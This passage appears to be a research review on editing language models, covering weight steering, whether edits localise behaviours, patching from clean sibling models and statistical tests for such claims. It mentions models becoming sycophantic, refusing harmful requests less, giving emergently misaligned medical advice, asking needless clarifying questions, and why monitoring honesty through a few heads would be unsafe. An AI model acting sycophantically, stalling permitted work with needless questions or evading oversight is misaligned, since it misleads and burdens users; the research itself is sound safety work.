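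In the experiments, contrastive weight steering reduced sycophancy and could also induce misalignment. It often generalised further than activation steering. On inputs unlike the training data, it controlled the behaviour more strongly before the model's general abilities declined.

Weight steering also helped with models that had become more sycophantic, or less likely to refuse harmful requests, while learning a specific task. It partly reversed both changes and preserved the gains on the task. It didn't need a clean sibling with the same skill, because the direction came from the two small fine-tunes.

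## How can one verify that the right behaviour was transferred?

Successfully changing a model's behaviour with an edit is weak evidence of where the model produces that behaviour, because an edit can often steer a network's output from many different places. Yet when an edit makes a model less sycophantic, researchers often take this as evidence that the edited components produce the sycophancy.

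### Random heads that work as well as chosen ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads. Their test set, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a linear classifier on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. At each of these heads, they added the average difference between its activations on truthful and false answers. They scored the model's written answers by truthfulness times informativeness, so it could not do well by dodging every question.

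Editing the chosen heads worked much better than making the same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads, and many of the random edits had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have accepted this as good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple addition with the best edit they could find. If o is the combined output of the heads in a layer and W the matrix that writes it to the residual stream, their edit adds

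(a·o)·Wb

to the stream. The vector b determines what the edit writes, and its entries are zero except at the selected heads. The vector a determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input. They trained both on pairs of truthful and false answers, with a preference method related to DPO. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as one that could use every head. At random heads, it often worked just as well.

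Editing a single head could be enough. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited one at a time, five matched the edit that used all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If this sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work as well. However, a single-head edit confines only b to that head, so the vector a can still respond to every head in the layer.

The simple edit probably favoured the chosen heads because it used the same activations as the classifiers. At heads where the classifier was inaccurate, the average difference was probably mostly noise, so adding it did little. A better edit at those heads could still succeed.

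These results refute the idea that the 16 heads are a special location for truthfulness. Monitoring the model's honesty by watching them would be unsafe, because a change elsewhere could alter its answers just as much. The edit is still useful to someone who only wants more truthful answers, even if editing other heads would have worked equally well.

The problem is less serious for cross-model patching, because the sibling supplies the activations and the patch has no parameters to adjust. A trained edit has many, so it may find a roundabout way to the desired output. The failure of random neurons in Chen and colleagues' experiment is therefore much better evidence about location than a successful trained edit would be. But anyone who then trains an adapter at the patched components faces the same problem as Wang and Veitch.

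### Does localisation predict where editing works?

Even if many locations work, a map of the network would be useful if it pointed to the better ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) obtained the first negative result in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing. They added noise to the words for its subject, such as "Paris", which made the model lose the answer, then restored the original MLP activations in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They edited each fact with ROME, which changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer.

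ROME generally worked no better on facts with a stronger tracing effect at the edited layer. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Over all combinations, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

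The link was clearest in a task that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing. This suggests that a localisation experiment predicts an edit better when it closely resembles the edit. Weight grafting is the extreme case, because the experiment and the edit are the same operation. That may be why grafts chosen by Weight Patching did better than those chosen by activation patching in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

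Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the residual stream gathers across many others. Tracing finds where a model currently carries a fact, but an editor needs to find where a change can alter the output.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that how closely editing success follows the tracing effect depends on the model. They studied masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. They edited facts in four neighbouring MLP layers at a time, moved this window through the network, and compared the success of the edits with the tracing effect in the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in later layers after the tracing effect had faded. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with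 tracing in both models, so poor localisation does not explain the low correlation in Dream. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them out.

The 0.98 is compatible with the GPT-J result because Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer. A map can show which layers are good to edit on average without showing where to edit a particular fact.

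### Five models and two failed rules

Behaviours such as refusal may differ from facts. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested localised editing on a behaviour, though without a sibling model. Its language models acted as assistants handling short requests about three items. When asked to send the draft addressed to Sam, a model would often ask which draft the user meant, even when only one was addressed to Sam. The aim was to stop these needless questions but keep the useful ones.

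In each of five models, a direction in the residual stream controlled the choice between asking and acting. Moving the activation along this direction at the last token of the prompt turned most needless questions into actions. Two LoRA adapters were then trained on the same corrected examples, one confined to the layers around this intervention and one covering all layers. To pass, an adapter had to at least halve both the supervisor's corrections and the overall burden of supervision, without reducing useful questions by more than 10 in about 100 or general ability by more than 5 points.

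| Model | Needless questions removed by moving along the direction | Adapter in located layers: runs passed | Adapter in all layers: runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localisation succeeded in all five models, but the localised adapter passed reliably only in Qwen. That success may not be due to the location, because the localised adapter also had fewer than a quarter as many weights as the adapter it was compared with. A fairer comparison would train an adapter of the same size in other layers.

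Before evaluating the edited models, the researchers wrote down which models they expected to suit localised editing. They had noticed that the direction for asking was nearly perpendicular to a direction for question style in Qwen (cosine 0.12), while the two overlapped in Gemma (0.52), so they predicted that localised editing would work where the cosine was low. OLMo-3 had the lowest cosine, 0.07, but the localised adapter failed there while the full one passed.

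The researchers then proposed that the location's depth in the network mattered, since it was shallower in OLMo-3 than in Qwen or Gemma. For Phi-4, the cosine rule predicted a full pass, while the depth rule predicted that too many useful questions would disappear. In the test, enough useful questions remained, but the cost of supervision fell by only 28%, so both rules were wrong. As they had decided earlier, the researchers did not fit a third rule to the same few models.

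### Does the location matter for how long an edit lasts?

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, has raised similar doubts about location. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a network removed knowledge just as effectively as changing the supposedly relevant ones.

Most such experiments test only what the model writes, and its weights can still contain information that it doesn't write. For *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion weights so that they knew where the information was. The models learned the personal details of six groups of invented people, and training on each group's details could change only that group's 5% of the eligible weights, selected at random beforehand. Existing unlearning methods did well when judged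 by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks designed to recover the details could succeed. A simple method restricted to the correct weights erased the details thoroughly and resisted these attacks.

Editing the right location may therefore matter more for making a change last than for making it work at first. But ordinary training doesn't confine information to a known 5% of the weights, so an editor can't count on finding such a clearly defined set of weights to change.

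Side effects may depend less on where the model is edited than on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the knowledge it should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. With every method, models that represented the two kinds of knowledge more separately lost less of what they were meant to keep.

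### Testing whether the location matters

Since localisation doesn't reliably predict which edits will work, each claim about an edit needs its own test. Testing can start by comparing the chosen components with random sets of the same kind, drawn from the same layers and with the same number of weights, to check whether any change of that size in those layers would have worked. One random set is not enough, because a chosen set that was no better than random would beat it half the time. It would beat all of 19 random sets only one time in 20.

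The random change should also be as strong as the real one. Zavattari and colleagues found that random directions removed almost no needless questions, but they tested these directions only with a recipe that moved the activations very little. At that lower strength, the learned direction itself removed only 12% to 20% of needless questions in four of the five models.

For a trained edit, the researcher should also look for the best edit at other locations. If those edits do equally well, the original location is not special. This comparison also rules out the problem that misled earlier work on Alpaca, where the chosen heads merely suited a particular editing method. The training settings should be tuned separately for each location. Wang and Veitch, for example, used a learning rate 20 times as high for a single head as for all heads.

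Another test is to repeat the entire search on a control fine-tune. If the search selects the same components, they probably carry the topic, the format or the general effects of tuning. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used a control fine-tune in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B descriptions of medical emergencies, with and without the words "but it's probably something serious". The extra words made the clean model recommend urgent care more often but had almost no effect on a version tuned on bad medical advice. The bad advice may not be the cause, because a version tuned on creative writing also showed no significant response, and the difference between the two tuned versions was well within the range of chance.

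Copying in both directions rules out the possibility that a patch works only by disrupting the unwanted behaviour. If it did, the reverse copy would not produce that behaviour in the sibling. The August 2026 experiment with 17 attention heads did not include this reverse test. A failure in one direction doesn't by itself show that the location is wrong.

Ciaperoni and colleagues combined several of these tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 24 layers. They counted how often each version recommended urgent care in 93 emergencies:

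| Version | Urgent care recommended |
|---|---|
| Clean model | 29.0% |
| Tuned on bad advice | 10.8% |
| Tuned on bad advice, with the clean model's state at layer 22 | 22.6% |
| Tuned on bad advice, with the clean model's state at layer 3 | 7.5% |
| Clean model, with the badly advised model's state at layer 22 | 10.8% |
| Tuned on correct advice | 36.6% |
| Tuned on correct advice, with the clean model's state at layer 22 | 28.0% |

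The control tuned on correct advice shows that medical training alone did not cause the fall. Patching also worked in both directions. But the evidence for layer 22 in particular is weak, because patching the whole residual stream there also brings in the contributions of the earlier layers, which make up nearly all of the model. Both tuned models moved towards the clean model's rate, as one would expect from such a patch. A patch at layer 3 is not a fair comparison, since 21 layers of tuned weights come after it. Swapping only what each layer adds to the stream would be a better test of location.

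### Testing whether the behaviour changed

An edit at the right place may still change more or less of the model's behaviour than the researcher intended. Held-out prompts from new domains test whether the edit works only for the topics and wording used to develop it. For a model tuned on bad medical advice, these prompts should include medical subjects not used in the search, questions about money or law, and the broad questions that reveal emergent misalignment. They should also use different templates, because tuned behaviour can depend on fixed tokens in the prompt.

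People or a separate model should judge complete written answers without knowing which version wrote them. Otherwise, a better score could come from a change that affects only the listed options in a multiple-choice test, or from a judge who favours the expected winner. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a true answer from 0.1% to 0.4%, while a false answer stays at 0.2%. The model now gets a multiple-choice question with these two options right, but it will almost always write something else when it answers freely. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores but had none in written answers. In the 17-head experiment, a multiple-choice score greatly overstated the effect of adding a direction.

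An automatic judge needs checking as well. Zavattari and colleagues used a program to decide when an assistant had made a mistake, then asked an independent person to judge 60 shuffled episodes. Steering reduced the need for corrections by 81% according to the person and 87% according to the program. Using more than one measure also helps. In the experiment with the small Qwen model, a language model rated the patched answers slightly safer than the clean model's, which suggests full recovery, but counting recommendations of urgent care gives a recovery of only 65%.

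Tests of unrelated abilities rule out the possibility that the edit improved the target score by damaging the model. These tests should include cases that closely resemble the target but call for a different response. After the localised edit, Gemma acted on all 100 clear requests, a perfect score for avoiding needless questions. But it also acted on all 100 ambiguous requests, where it should have asked for clarification, because the adapter had taught it never to ask. A general knowledge test might not have revealed this. For a safety edit, the equivalent cases are harmless requests that sound dangerous.

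An edit can also introduce new faults, so it is worth reading a sample of answers. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, the adapter covering all layers made Qwen repeat questions that the user had already answered.

Finally, the researcher should train the edited model further and test it again to check whether the edit only hid the old behaviour. The extra training should include harmless data and, for a harder test, a small amount of data related to the fault. The sibling should receive the same training for comparison. If both models deteriorate equally, the edit is no more fragile than the behaviour it copied.

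### What 36 answers can establish

In the 17-head experiment, the patched model gave 27 safe answers to 36 questions and the clean model gave 30. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally safe. Their rates are 75.0% and 83.3%, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.750 × 0.250/36 + 0.833 × 0.167/36) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −10 to +27 points. The clean model could be considerably safer, or the patched model could be somewhat safer, so the data neither show nor exclude equality. The improvement over the unpatched model, which gave 3 safe answers, is much clearer. That gap is 67 points, with an interval from about 50 to 83.

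The two models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis is better. It compares the answers question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Let b be the number of questions that only the clean model answered safely, and c the number that only the patched model did. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

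Here b − c must be 3, but the totals do not determine b and c individually. If b is 3 and c is 0, the standard error is 4.6 points, about half the earlier figure. If b is 6 and c is 3, it is 8.2 points. Pairing helps when the models tend to fail on the same questions. If they fail on entirely different ones, with b at 9 and c at 6, the standard error rises to 10.7 points, which the calculation that assumes independence slightly underestimates.

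An exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions where the models disagree, suits such small numbers. With b = 3 and c = 0, its p-value is the chance that three coin tosses all give the same result, which is one in four. Even this most favourable case is therefore not evidence of a difference or of equality. To support a claim of equal safety, the researcher has to decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable and then show that the confidence interval for the gap stays within that limit.

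If both models are safe about 80% of the time, an unpaired comparison needs about 490 questions to estimate the gap between their safety rates to within 5 percentage points. A paired comparison needs only about 150 if the models disagree on a tenth of the questions.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Another training run could produce a different model and a different result. In three complete repetitions of the localised edit of Phi-4, supervision cost fell by 28%, 49.5% and 72%. The threshold for passing was a 50% reduction, so a single run could have shown a clear failure, a near miss or a clear success.

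### What a report should contain

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten standards for explaining how a model's behaviour changed between two versions. They sort them into four groups:

- *Comparability:* test both versions under the same conditions, name the parts of the network that changed, and connect these changes to the change in behaviour.
- *Validity:* check that the explanation holds for reworded prompts and repeated training, and use a control fine-tune to show that it is specific to the training in question.
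- *Actionability:* test the explanation by intervening in the model, and identify a practical way to control the behaviour with little other damage.
- *Monitoring:* find out when during training the change began, link every claim to the data and code behind it, and state clearly which findings are correlations and which come from interventions.

The researchers also filled in a sample report for the small Qwen model. It gives the confidence interval for the fall in urgent-care recommendations, the results of the controls and the limits of each method. It lists as an open question when in training the fault appeared, because they had not examined intermediate versions. But it omits results on unrelated abilities and a search for equally good edits elsewhere, both of which a report on an edited model needs.

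Verification should also include a fresh measurement of the unedited model, using the same program that tests the edited one. Zavattari and colleagues found that their program had failed to stop OLMo-3 at the end of its reply, which added a stray word to the answer. This made the unedited model look worse than it was and every edit look better. They noticed only because the program's results did not match those from the earlier data collection.

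The report should also include the success criteria, the number of locations tried and the failed runs. Someone who tries 50 locations and reports only the best will probably overstate how well the edit works, unless they confirm the result on fresh questions.

### Which conclusions the results permit

The rows below can apply together, and each conclusion covers only the models and prompts that the researcher tested.

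| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The edit improves judged answers, but the researcher tried no other location | The edit is useful. Its success is little evidence about where the behaviour arises. |
| Patching the chosen components works much better than patching many matched random sets | The chosen set carries part of the difference, though some members may only pass it on. |
| The chosen components win with a simple edit, but the best edits elsewhere do equally well | The simple edit suits these components. They are not a privileged location. |
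| Copying activations works, but copying the same components' weights does not | The components probably pass on a change made elsewhere, or need other changed weights to work. |
| The same search on a control fine-tune selects the same components | The components probably reflect topic, format or tuning in general. |
| Copying repairs the original, but the reverse copy does not damage the sibling | The components can restore the good behaviour. There is no evidence that they are enough to install the fault. |
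| Multiple-choice scores recover, but written answers do not | The edit changed preferences among the listed options, with no demonstrated transfer of the behaviour. |
| The target behaviour improves, but similar cases that need another response get worse | The edit taught a cruder rule than the sibling follows. |
| The fault returns after further training that leaves the sibling unaffected | The edit suppressed the fault without removing it reliably. |
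| The interval for the gap to the sibling includes both zero and an unacceptable difference | The test is too small to decide whether the edited model matches the sibling. |
| The chosen location beats matched sets and the best edits elsewhere, the control search selects different components, and copying works in both directions | There is strong evidence that the location matters for this behaviour. |
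| Written answers match the sibling's within a margin set in advance, also in new domains and after further training, and other abilities stay within their limits | The edit transferred the behaviour with acceptable side effects, whether or not its location is special. |
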